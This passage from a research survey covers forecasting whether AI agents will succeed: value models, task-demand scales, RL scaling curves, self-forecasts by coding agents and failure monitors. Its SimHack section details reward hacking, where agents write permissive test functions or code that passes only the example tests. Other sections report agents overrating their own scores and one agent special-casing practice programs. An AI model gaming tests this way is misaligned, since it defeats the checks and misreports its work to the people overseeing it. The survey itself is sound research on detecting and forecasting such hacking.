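where Y is the result and X the task. The first term on the right is what the record alone reveals about the result, and the second is what the task adds once the record is known. They prove that the first term is above zero whenever the agents differ in strength. They also argue, without proof, that training will pick it up first because it is simpler to learn.

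Their remedy is a ranking loss. It takes two tasks from the same agent's results, one that the agent solved (i) and one that it failed (j), and compares their scores:

loss = −log σ(s(i, C) − s(j, C))

Here s is the forecast in log-odds, and σ converts log-odds to a probability. The shortcut gives both tasks the same score, so the difference is 0 and the loss stays at 0.69 however strong the agent is. If the solved task scores 2 points higher, the loss drops to 0.13. Raising every score for a strong agent does not reduce the loss, because the increase cancels in the subtraction, so the forecaster has to tell the tasks apart.

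Because of the same cancellation, V0 cannot learn from the ranking loss whether a strong agent succeeds 60% or 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with cross-entropy, giving the ranking loss a quarter of the weight. In their comparison of training losses, the AUROC within agents was 0.705 with both, 0.686 with cross-entropy alone and 0.578 with the ranking loss alone. The shortcut by itself would have scored 0.5, so V0's predictions already depended on the task with cross-entropy alone, and adding the ranking loss raised the AUROC by only 0.02. The shortcut seems to have been a smaller problem in practice than in theory.

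The main comparison used three measures. AUROC within agents measures how well a forecaster can tell which problems a given copy will solve. Pairwise accuracy is the share of cases in which the forecaster picks the better of two copies on the same problem. The third, which Zhang and colleagues call calibration error, is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the success rate over ten attempts, so it reflects discrimination as well as calibration. The table gives averages over the three models.

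| Forecaster | AUROC within agents, first pass through the problems | AUROC within agents, all passes | Pairwise accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on the same problem in the previous pass | – | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Reward model with 72 billion parameters | 0.60 | 0.62 | – | 0.61 |
| Average result on the 64 most similar past problems | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary value model, updated at every step | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.12 |
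| Value model retrained from scratch at every step | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| V0 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.09 |

The reward model was given only the problem, with no information about the agent, so at best it could estimate the problem's general difficulty. Its squared error was much larger than a constant forecast of 0.5 would give, which suggests that its scores were not on the scale of a success rate. V0's lead over the ordinary value model was largest in the first pass through the problems. The lead was smaller over all of training, and very small with the 4-billion-parameter model (0.904 against 0.898).

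The copy of the agent in this test was new to V0, but V0 might have trained on the same problem with an earlier copy, which would make the result less impressive. Repeating the previous result, which takes only memory, gives an AUROC of 0.81 (first row of the table). Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter test, in which they kept the test problems out of V0's training.

| Forecaster | AUROC within agents | Pairwise accuracy | Squared error |
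|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value model | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| V0 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |

On unseen problems, the ordinary value model was close to chance at predicting which ones an agent would solve. V0's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.70, while its pairwise accuracy, which measures how often it picks the better of two copies, fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. Picking the better copy depends mostly on knowing which is stronger overall, so V0's predictions of general strength carried over to unseen problems better than its predictions about particular tasks. These unseen problems still came from the same collection as the training problems. Zhang and colleagues also report that V0's AUROC remained stable when they moved it from early to late stages of training, from weaker to stronger models, and from its usual problems to harder mathematics and general science.

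Some uses do not require great accuracy. GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the agent always solves or never solves, because every attempt then earns the same reward. Zhang and colleagues used V0's forecasts to decide how many attempts to spend on each one. If p is the forecast and n the number of attempts, they measure the usefulness of a problem by

n(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹]

which is the expected number of failures, counting only groups that also contain a success. For eight attempts this comes to 0.8 at p = 0.9, 4.0 at 0.5, 3.8 at 0.1 and 0.5 at 0.01. Mistaking a success rate of 0.1 for 0.5 therefore does almost no harm, although mistaking 0.01 for 0.1 wastes attempts. Allocating attempts with V0 raised the agent's result on a benchmark of olympiad problems by about 2% over allocation without it.

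### Comparing task demands with abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe tasks using features whose meaning a person can check, unlike V0's. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with descriptions and examples for every level. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a multiple-choice question is easier to get right by luck. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

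The same scales also measure a model's abilities. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly, estimated from questions whose other demands are no higher than that level. For example, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, and the model answered 90.5% of that set correctly. It scored 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. It scored only 59.1% on the science questions of GPQA, which require less reasoning but a lot of specialist knowledge.

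Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict the probability of success from a question's 19 numbers. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 language models, using that model's results. A new model therefore has to answer a set of rated questions first, but no one has to run it on the new task. They compared the forests with two forecasters that used the question's text. One was a random forest that used averaged word embeddings (numbers that represent the meaning of words), and the other was a version of Llama, an open-weight language model, fine-tuned to predict success. The results below are averages that give more weight to more accurate models.

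| Test questions | Measure | Task demands | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | AUROC | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| | Calibration error | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| New tasks | AUROC | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| | Calibration error | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| New benchmarks | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| | Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The fine-tuned Llama distinguished successes from failures as well as the demand scales did on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the scales' ability to do this fell the least, and their predictions stayed much better calibrated. Word embeddings did worse than chance, which suggests that they had mainly learned which benchmark a task came from and how often each model succeeded on it.

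An earlier version of the study, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), lists the results for each model. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand scales fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks. For OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71, and other reasoning models showed similar drops. Zhou and colleagues give two likely reasons: the 20 benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and they contain few questions hard enough for the best models to fail. Better questions could fix both problems, but the second will recur as models improve. The newest models in the study are from around the start of 2025, and later ones would probably find even fewer of its questions difficult.

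Forecasting from the wording of the question alone did much worse in *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for pairs of a language model and a success forecaster. It combined 41 language models with 12 simple forecasters, which were trained on part of MMLU-Pro, a single benchmark of exam-style questions, and tested on the rest. Most had an AUROC close to 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues probably got a higher AUROC, 0.81, because their questions came from 20 benchmarks, some easy and some hard, so a forecaster could do well by recognising which benchmark a question came from. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found the same effect for coding tasks.

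Pacchiardi and colleagues also used a measure closer to how a supervisor would use a forecast. The supervisor accepts the questions with the highest forecasts and refuses the rest, and its score is the largest share it can accept while keeping errors among the accepted answers below a limit. Suppose a model answers 75% of the questions correctly, about the accuracy of the best model they tested, and the limit is 10%. A perfect supervisor could accept 83% of the questions, made up of all the correct answers and a few wrong ones. A supervisor that chose at random could not meet the limit, because a quarter of the answers it accepted would be wrong. The forecasters did fairly well with a 20% limit, but the share they could accept dropped sharply at 10% and was near zero for all of them at limits stricter than 5%. The shares were lower still on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks that none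 of the forecasters had trained on. Different pairs of model and forecaster also did best there, so good results on familiar questions were a poor guide to which forecaster to trust on new ones.

These studies mostly concern questions with short answers. A coding agent's chance of success also depends on what it finds in the project and how it recovers from mistakes. The demand scales have had little testing on such work.

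### Extrapolating a training run

All of these forecasters assume that the agent will stay as it is. During reinforcement learning it improves, and developers would like to know early on how good it will become, because a long run is expensive. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit a curve to the first part of a run and extend it:

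R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the average reward, here the share of mathematics problems solved, after an amount of computation C. R₀ is the reward at the start, A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose R₀ is 0.3, A is 0.6, B is 1 and C_mid is 5,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour). The forecast is 0.45 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.50 after 10,000 and 0.59 after 100,000.

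Khatri and colleagues measured the points for the curve on 1,000 problems set aside from the training collection, which the agent attempted 16 times each after every 100 training steps. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made it unstable. In their longest run, which used a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours and continued training to 100,000. The measured rewards stayed close to the forecast. With a larger model, they fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours and checked the forecast up to 45,000. The tests therefore cover forecasts to between two and three times the computation already used, on new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

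Much longer extrapolations would be risky, because quite different curves can agree over the fitted range. For example, a curve with the same starting reward but a ceiling of 0.7, a C_mid of 10,000 and a B of 0.737 stays within about 0.01 of the curve above between 1,500 and 10,000 GPU-hours, a difference that is hard to detect in noisy measurements. At 100,000 GPU-hours, it gives 0.64 instead of 0.59. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows the same problem with real data. Two kinds of curve were fitted to a 14-billion-parameter model's scores on five benchmarks, one that levels off and one that keeps rising with the logarithm of computation. Both fitted the observed range well, although they imply very different results for a much longer run.

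A curve also applies only to the training method it was fitted on. When Khatri and colleagues changed the numerical precision of the model's last layer, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives, which is a good reason to compare fitted curves as well as early scores. Other methods became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The fitted curve could not have forecast a collapse, because it can only rise toward its ceiling. Fitting a curve for a new method also requires data from at least the start of a run, so these forecasts cannot be made before training.

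### Forecasting reward hacking before training

An accurate curve of the reward R can give no information about U, the intended value. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. Code that runs earns 0.5, and it earns another 3 if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the agent can cheat. Suppose all of an agent's programs run and 60% of them pass the real tests. Its average reward is 0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.3. If only 5% passed the real tests and another 55% cheated the weaker check, the average would also be 2.3. A supervisor that correctly forecast a rise to 2.3 would still not know whether the agent had learned to program.

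Deng and colleagues built SimHack, a simulator that makes separate forecasts for the two ways of earning reward. It aims to predict the onset of reward hacking, which they define as the first training step at which at least half of the agent's attempts are hacks. The forecast is based on the training plan: the starting model, the problems and their order, the learning rate, and the number of attempts per problem.

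Most of the experiments used 992 problems with a loophole in the testing. The prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but does not show that function, so the agent can write its own version that accepts anything. Every attempt gets one of three labels:

- *correct*, if the code passes the real tests and does not tamper with the testing;
- *hacking*, if the agent writes a run_tests() that lets its failing code pass or that is too weak to be a fair test, even if the code itself works;
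- *other*, which covers the remaining failures.

In a second set of 950 problems, the prompt shows a few example tests, and hacking means writing code that passes only those examples.

A simulation then goes through these steps.

1. The starting model attempts every problem many times (1,024 times each in the first set). The results give the initial probability of each label on each problem.
2. SimHack takes the problems that the plan schedules for the first training step and draws the planned number of attempts from these probabilities. No language model runs at this point, so the draws cost almost nothing.
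3. It compares the reward of each simulated attempt with the others on the same problem, as GRPO would.
4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those that were not in the batch, because learning to cheat on one problem can make cheating more likely on others.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 to the end of the planned run and notes when hacking reaches half of the attempts. A hundred such simulations give a range of possible onsets.

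Step 3 explains how a rare hack can take over. If 15 of 16 attempts at a problem run but fail and the other is a successful hack, the average reward is 0.69 and the standard deviation is 0.73. The hack's reward of 3.5 is then 3.9 standard deviations above average, while each failure is only 0.26 below, so training reinforces the hack very strongly. It would reinforce a single correct solution among 15 such failures just as strongly, because a correct solution earns the same reward.

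For step 4, Deng and colleagues give the update in a simplified form:

S(t+1) ∝ α × S(t) + β

S(t) contains the probabilities of the three labels for each problem at step t. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the simulated attempts in the batch. The real program applies the rule to log-odds, which keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, and smooths the changes over several steps. Suppose a problem starts at 10% correct, 1% hacking and 89% other. If the log-odds of hacking relative to "other" rise by 3 and nothing else changes, hacking rises to 17% and the share of correct solutions falls to 8%.

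The simulator learns α and β from real training runs, which Deng and colleagues call reference runs. It adjusts its parameters until the mix of labels it predicts at each step matches the mix in those runs as closely as possible. To allow for effects between problems, it learns two short lists of numbers for each problem, one for how strongly it influences the others and one for how strongly they influence it. In the second set of problems, a program written for the most influential problem returned memorised answers for three grid sizes and 0 for everything else.

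### How accurate the simulations were

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs under 33 settings, with more than 19.3 million attempts in total. The computation took about 9,000 GPU-hours. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, all under one training plan. They then forecast the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight plans and compared the forecasts with real runs.

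They also used real runs to forecast other real runs, as a benchmark for accuracy. They randomly split each plan's ten runs into five for forecasting and five for testing, and averaged the results over 100 splits.

| Forecast from | Error in median onset | Loss on early onsets | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same plan | 23.5% | 0.083 | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.079 | 0.85 |

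The middle column gives the score for forecasts of the step by which a fifth of the runs have reached onset. The score penalizes a forecast more for being too late than for being too early. The rank correlation is 1 if the forecasts put the eight plans in the right order.

SimHack's simulations can forecast the onset better than five real training runs because the onset varies a lot between runs of the same plan. The median of five runs is therefore a noisy estimate, while the median of 100 simulations has little sampling noise. More real runs would narrow the gap and might reverse it. SimHack's advantage was also mostly in forecasting the typical onset. On early onsets, which matter more to a developer who wants to stop in time, the two methods were about equal, and five real runs did better on three of the eight plans.

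Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight plans, which used a lower learning rate. This is probably because hacking never reached half of the attempts, and Deng and colleagues set the onset to the last step in such cases. Without this plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

The forecasts were useful because a plan's risk was not obvious from the starting model. Some models that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the onset. With more attempts per problem, the onset came earlier, probably because a rare hack was easier to find. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a hack, the chance of at least one hack is 15% in 16 attempts and 47% in 64. Starting with the easy problems also led to an early onset. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

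They also used SimHack to choose the order of the problems. They designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, kept the four that did best in simulation, and trained real models on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four ordinary orders, and just before it began, the agents honestly solved 4.7% (relative) more problems. It is unclear how much of the delay is due to the simulator, because they did not report training on the hand-designed orders they had discarded after simulation. Over all eight orders, though, the simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79.

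Screening plans this way takes relatively little compute if there are many to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU-hours each. That total excludes the initial attempts, which numbered about a million for the first set of problems.

SimHack's main limitation is that it can only simulate training on problems that appeared in its reference runs, because it learns separate numbers for each problem. The tests varied the model's size, the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts, but each forecast used reference runs with the same loophole as the run being forecast. Nearly all the numerical evidence comes from the first loophole, and the largest model tested had 4 billion parameters.

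SimHack also requires someone to have found the loophole and written a detector for it. If an agent learned to exploit a gap in the real tests, its attempts would get the label "correct". The simulator could then forecast a rising share of correct solutions, and the labels in the real run would match the forecast.

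## Forecasting the outcome of long agent runs

Coding agents often work on one task for minutes or hours, so a supervisor has a lot to read before the hidden tests run. Two studies from 2026 asked language models to forecast the outcomes of such runs. Kaddour and colleagues used coding tasks with a pass-or-fail result, and *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) used engineering jobs that last 4 to 18 hours and end in a score. In both, the forecaster was mostly the model that did the work, so the studies mainly show how well models forecast their own results. Other studies trained a separate model to predict failure from the transcript.

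### Forecasts for a coding agent

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, where a fix changes 107 lines in four files on average. Three models attempted every task, in runs of up to about 15 minutes, and other copies of the same model, acting as supervisors, forecast the chance of success. Supervisors forecasting before the run could read the project and its history but could not run code. Those forecasting after the run also had the patch, which one supervisor reviewed in the ordinary way and another was told to check for bugs. The table gives the average forecasts and the AUROC, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them.

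| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

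Every average forecast was too high. Of the forecasts for runs that failed, 62% gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful runs gave less than 30%. The Brier scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.77, all worse than the 0.25 a supervisor would get by always answering 50%. Discrimination was also weak, with only one interval in the table entirely above 0.5.

Part of the overestimate may come from the benchmark, because the reviewers had to estimate whether the patch was correct, which is closer to U than to R, and some SWE-bench Pro tests reject correct patches. But even if the tests had rejected a correct patch on every one of the roughly 30% of tasks that OpenAI's audit estimated to be broken, the true success rates would be about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the forecasts of 73%, 77% and 61%. The remaining difference would be small for Claude.

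A supervisor could also report separately that a task description is too vague. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents give one number for their confidence in the next action and another for how much the request left open. Half of the test tasks lacked necessary details. On average over five models, agents that gave two numbers were better at asking for clarification on the tasks that needed it than agents that gave a single confidence score. The two test sets covered online shopping and simulated households, so it is unclear how well this would work for software.

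### Why seeing more of the run did not reliably help

For all three models, forecasts made before the run had a slightly higher AUROC than forecasts made after an ordinary review of the patch. The differences are between 0.02 and 0.09 and could be due to chance. It is still surprising that reviewing the finished patch did not clearly improve the forecasts.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the supervisor's attention away from what makes the task hard. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the run, the supervisor gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. After reading a tidy patch, the supervisor raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

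The design of the test may be another reason. Each model attempted each task once, so a supervisor can get a fairly good AUROC without the patch, just by judging how hard each task is. The patch helps only if the supervisor can find faults that the agent missed, which is hard for a copy of the same model because it is likely to overlook the same things.

Forecasts during the run changed a lot, but mostly not in a useful way. The AUROC is in brackets.

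| | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 27% |

Forecasts fell as the runs went on, about equally for those that would succeed and those that would fail. With GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the calibration error from 0.32 to 0.19 and left the AUROC at 0.53. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more on the successful runs (by 0.46, against 0.38 on the failed ones), when they should have fallen more on the failed ones. Three quarters of the way through, they averaged 17%, while reviewers of the finished patches put the chance of success at 61%. Forecasters probably underrate unfinished patches and overrate finished ones. Only Gemini got better at telling successful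 runs from failed ones during the run.

The direction of the change also varies between studies. Barkan, Black and Sourbut found in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. Most of the models tested predicted their own success better than chance, but newer and larger models were generally no better at it, except among Claude models.

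All three models gave lower forecasts when instructed to look for bugs. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell by about the same amount on good and bad patches, which improved calibration but not discrimination. Claude's and Gemini's fell more on bad patches than on good ones (0.18 against 0.05 for Gemini), but neither difference was statistically significant.

The instruction clearly helped in individual cases. An agent working on a library catalogue added a missing field to the list of data to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer read further, noticed that a later function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Bug-finding reviews took about twice as many steps as ordinary ones and cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

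### Forecasts for long engineering jobs

OWE-Bench has 26 tasks, such as speeding up a database, designing an electric aircraft or training a small model to solve chess puzzles. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result. The agent can test its work on provided cases, but the final score comes from hidden ones. Cole and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the deployment gap. They could measure it on 21 tasks, where 14 models, including the best available in November 2026, made eight attempts each.

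After each attempt, the same model read the task and the run's log, then forecast both scores. For the hidden score, it also gave an 80% interval, a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The prompt included a note that the hidden cases might differ from the provided ones and a request to name the main risk.

All fourteen models overestimated their hidden scores, by 21 points on average. The average overestimate ranged from 13 points for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Gemini 4 Argon. The hidden score was within the model's interval in 55% of runs and below it in 44%. Scores dropped by an average of 18 points from the provided cases to the hidden ones, while the models predicted a drop of 5.5.

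Underestimating the drop accounts for about 12 of the 21 points, so the other 9 or so must come from overestimating the score on the provided cases. But forecasting that score more accurately would not have solved the problem. On the 14 tasks where the models forecast that score to within 5 points, they expected a drop of 7 points, but the actual drop was 20.

Two tasks had especially large gaps. One was to build a fault detector that works on unfamiliar machines, and the other was to develop a method for filling in areas hidden by clouds in satellite images of new regions. The models predicted drops of 15 to 18 points on these tasks, but the actual drops were 67 to 70. Without these two tasks, the average gap is 12 points.

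These figures probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary engineering work. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well, which favours tasks with unexpected difficulties. The forecasters also had to answer in one go, without tools to rerun or inspect anything. An audit found attempted cheating in only 1.3% of runs, so cheating cannot explain the overestimates.

More checking did not help much either. The logs of 89% of runs contained the agent's estimate of its own score, which was 25 points too high on average. In about half of the runs, the agent mentioned that its work might not carry over to new cases, but the forecasts for those runs were just as far off. In an experiment on two tasks, agents got another hour to improve finished work, and some were told to check every change against the provided cases. Those agents kept the original version more often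 than the others (18% of the time instead of 3%) but scored no better.

This is likely because the extra checks used the same provided cases. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol had to speed up an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It added shortcuts for the practice programs and measured its progress only on those. A supervisor reading the log of such a run sees one good result after another but can't tell from it how other programs would run.

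### Good rankings at the wrong level

The same agents were fairly good at identifying their best attempt. Averaged over tasks and models, the hidden score was 25.8 for an attempt picked at random, 32.2 for the attempt with the best score on the provided cases, and 38.0 for the best attempt in hindsight. Choosing by the provided cases therefore achieved about half of the possible gain over a random pick. Choosing by the models' forecasts achieved 41%, slightly less than the 50% for the provided cases on the same attempts. Within a single run, the version an agent submitted scored on average less than 2 points below its best version.

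A forecaster can rank attempts well and still be far off on their scores, because the two tasks depend on different information. Suppose three attempts have hidden scores of 20, 30 and 40, and the forecasts are 42, 51 and 60. The order is right, but the forecasts are 21 points too high on average. The supervisor needs to see differences between the attempts to rank them, and many of these differences show up on the provided cases. To predict the scores themselves, it also has to know how much harder the hidden cases are than the provided ones. That added difficulty affects all three attempts, so comparing them does not reveal it.

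Ranking also fails if the hidden cases test something quite different from the provided ones. The table shows the gap for five of the tasks and the share of the possible gain achieved by choosing according to the provided cases.

| Task | Deployment gap (points) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 0.1 | 99% |
| Concrete buildings | 3.1 | 74% |
| Aircraft design | 13.2 | 83% |
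| Compressing a log of database changes | 54.3 | 7% |
| Fault detection on new machines | 66.9 | 0% |

On the last task, every attempt got full marks on the provided data, so those scores could not be used to rank the attempts. Over all 21 tasks, the rank correlation between the gap and the share was −0.81. The ranking can still be accurate when the gap is moderate, as it was on the aircraft task.

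A forecast that ranks eight attempts correctly is enough to choose which one to submit, but deciding whether the best one is good enough to use requires an accurate forecast of its reward.

### Supervisors that differ from the agent

A different model might not share the agent's blind spots. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 25 tasks by having GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro review each other's patches. On average, GPT estimated a 74% chance of success for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini estimated 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher, which does not look like a preference for their own work. GPT did succeed more often on the full set of tasks, but only by 13 points. The forecasts were still too high, and with so few patches the AUROC values are too uncertain to compare.

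*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison. Its monitor, also named StopLoss, is a group of small language models trained to predict from part of a transcript whether a coding run will fail. The monitor first checks a run after five steps and then every three steps, reading only the step number and the last three actions with their results. The researchers gave the same excerpts to larger models without special training. The table gives the AUROC on two benchmarks, measured at points where the runs had cost about the same.

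| Agent | Supervisor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 | 0.639 |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.651 |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| | StopLoss | 0.622 | 0.614 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.602 | 0.598 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.602 | 0.614 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 0.695 |
| | StopLoss | 0.561 | 0.579 |

Among the larger models, the agent's own model was never better than the others, although most differences were small. Claude Opus 5 was clearly the best supervisor, so a separate, stronger model can help. StopLoss was trained only on GPT runs and did worse on Claude runs. Before training, the same small models performed close to chance.

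Better forecasts did not always save money. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 spent on the runs. Claude Opus 5 avoided 16% of the agent's costs by stopping runs, but its checks added 45%. StopLoss cost $0.44 and reduced the cost per solved task by 4.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent. It did so by stopping only 5% of the failing runs, some of which would have been long and expensive.

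These AUROC values still compare runs on different tasks. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, separated difficulty from progress using 147,002 coding runs with repeated attempts at the same tasks. After 20,000 tokens, a trained monitor comparing runs on the same task had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. By then, agents had run tests in 88% of the runs in the main data set and edited code in 33%. The researchers also simulated stopping unpromising runs and starting again. This solved up to 2 percentage points more tasks than restarting the same number of runs at random, but the gain came almost entirely from not interrupting runs on easy tasks. In 216 of 224 settings, letting every run continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost.

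Failure becomes easier to detect later in a run, at least for weaker agents. For coding agents based on Llama-3 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. For a stronger coding agent, it stayed at about 0.50 even after twenty turns. On a benchmark with 17 agents, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest agent but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. These figures are based on only about 60 pairs of runs per agent on average, but the trend across all 17 agents was statistically significant. In a simulation with a fixed computing budget, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor's AUROC within tasks was at least 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for the early monitors.

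Some predictors learn from intermediate progress as well as the final result. To train the monitor in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the agent's commands from each past run and checked how many of the fail-to-pass tests the unfinished patch already passed. The controller gives the edits from a stopped run to the next attempt. They report that this raised one agent's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%, so most of the gain came from keeping the partial work.

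Researchers have built similar predictors for robots. *SAFE* (2025) reads the internal features of a model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and outputs a single failure score. It learned from successful and failed runs on several tasks and outperformed earlier detectors on tasks it had not seen. Such features can signal a failure before it is visible in the scene. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that such a predictor must be refitted for each robot policy, whereas one that only watches the robot can be used with many. They tested 27 models that judge robots from video. The best ones ranked complete runs well enough to choose between them, much like the agents in OWE-Bench. Their moment-to-moment scores tended to rise during a run even when the robot was making no progress, and no model gave a warning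 when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

### What recalibration can correct

Recalibration uses past results to adjust new forecasts. A common method, Platt scaling, converts a forecast p to log-odds and fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds of adjusted forecast = a × log-odds of p + b

Here b raises or lowers all forecasts, and a spreads them out or pulls them together. Rescaling can remove a constant overestimate, but as long as a is positive, it cannot change which of two runs has the higher forecast. After rescaling, GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts had almost no calibration error, but their AUROC was still 0.58. Calibrated forecasts with so little discrimination must nearly all be close to the average success rate of 35%. They reflect the agent's overall performance but are little help in judging a particular patch.

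A correction can go out of date when the tasks or the agent change. The simplest case is a change in the overall success rate, which alters how forecasts relate to results, as *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Suppose a supervisor is well calibrated on tasks where 35% of runs succeed and then moves to tasks where only 22% do. If successful and failed runs otherwise look the same as before, the odds of every forecast should be multiplied by

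(0.22/0.78) / (0.35/0.65) = 0.52

which turns a forecast of 50% into 34%. This requires an estimate of the new success rate. Twenty graded runs would give one with a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The correction fails if new failures differ from old ones. In OWE-Bench, scores dropped by an average of 17.6 points from the provided cases to the hidden ones. A supervisor that subtracted this average from every score on the provided cases would be right on average over the 21 tasks, but its forecasts would be about 17 points too low for the chess puzzles and 49 points too high for fault detection on new machines. Corrections do not carry over well between models either. Subtracting Beam 1.0's average overestimate of 13 points from Gemini 4 Argon's forecasts would leave them 27 points too high.

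Alarm thresholds can also become unreliable when new runs differ from past ones. Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the scores of past successful runs. With 99 such runs, a supervisor could take the highest failure score from each and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however poorly the scores predict failure. *SAFE* uses a version of this method in which the threshold changes during the run. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on it to make alarms more reliable when a robot meets conditions unlike those in its past runs.

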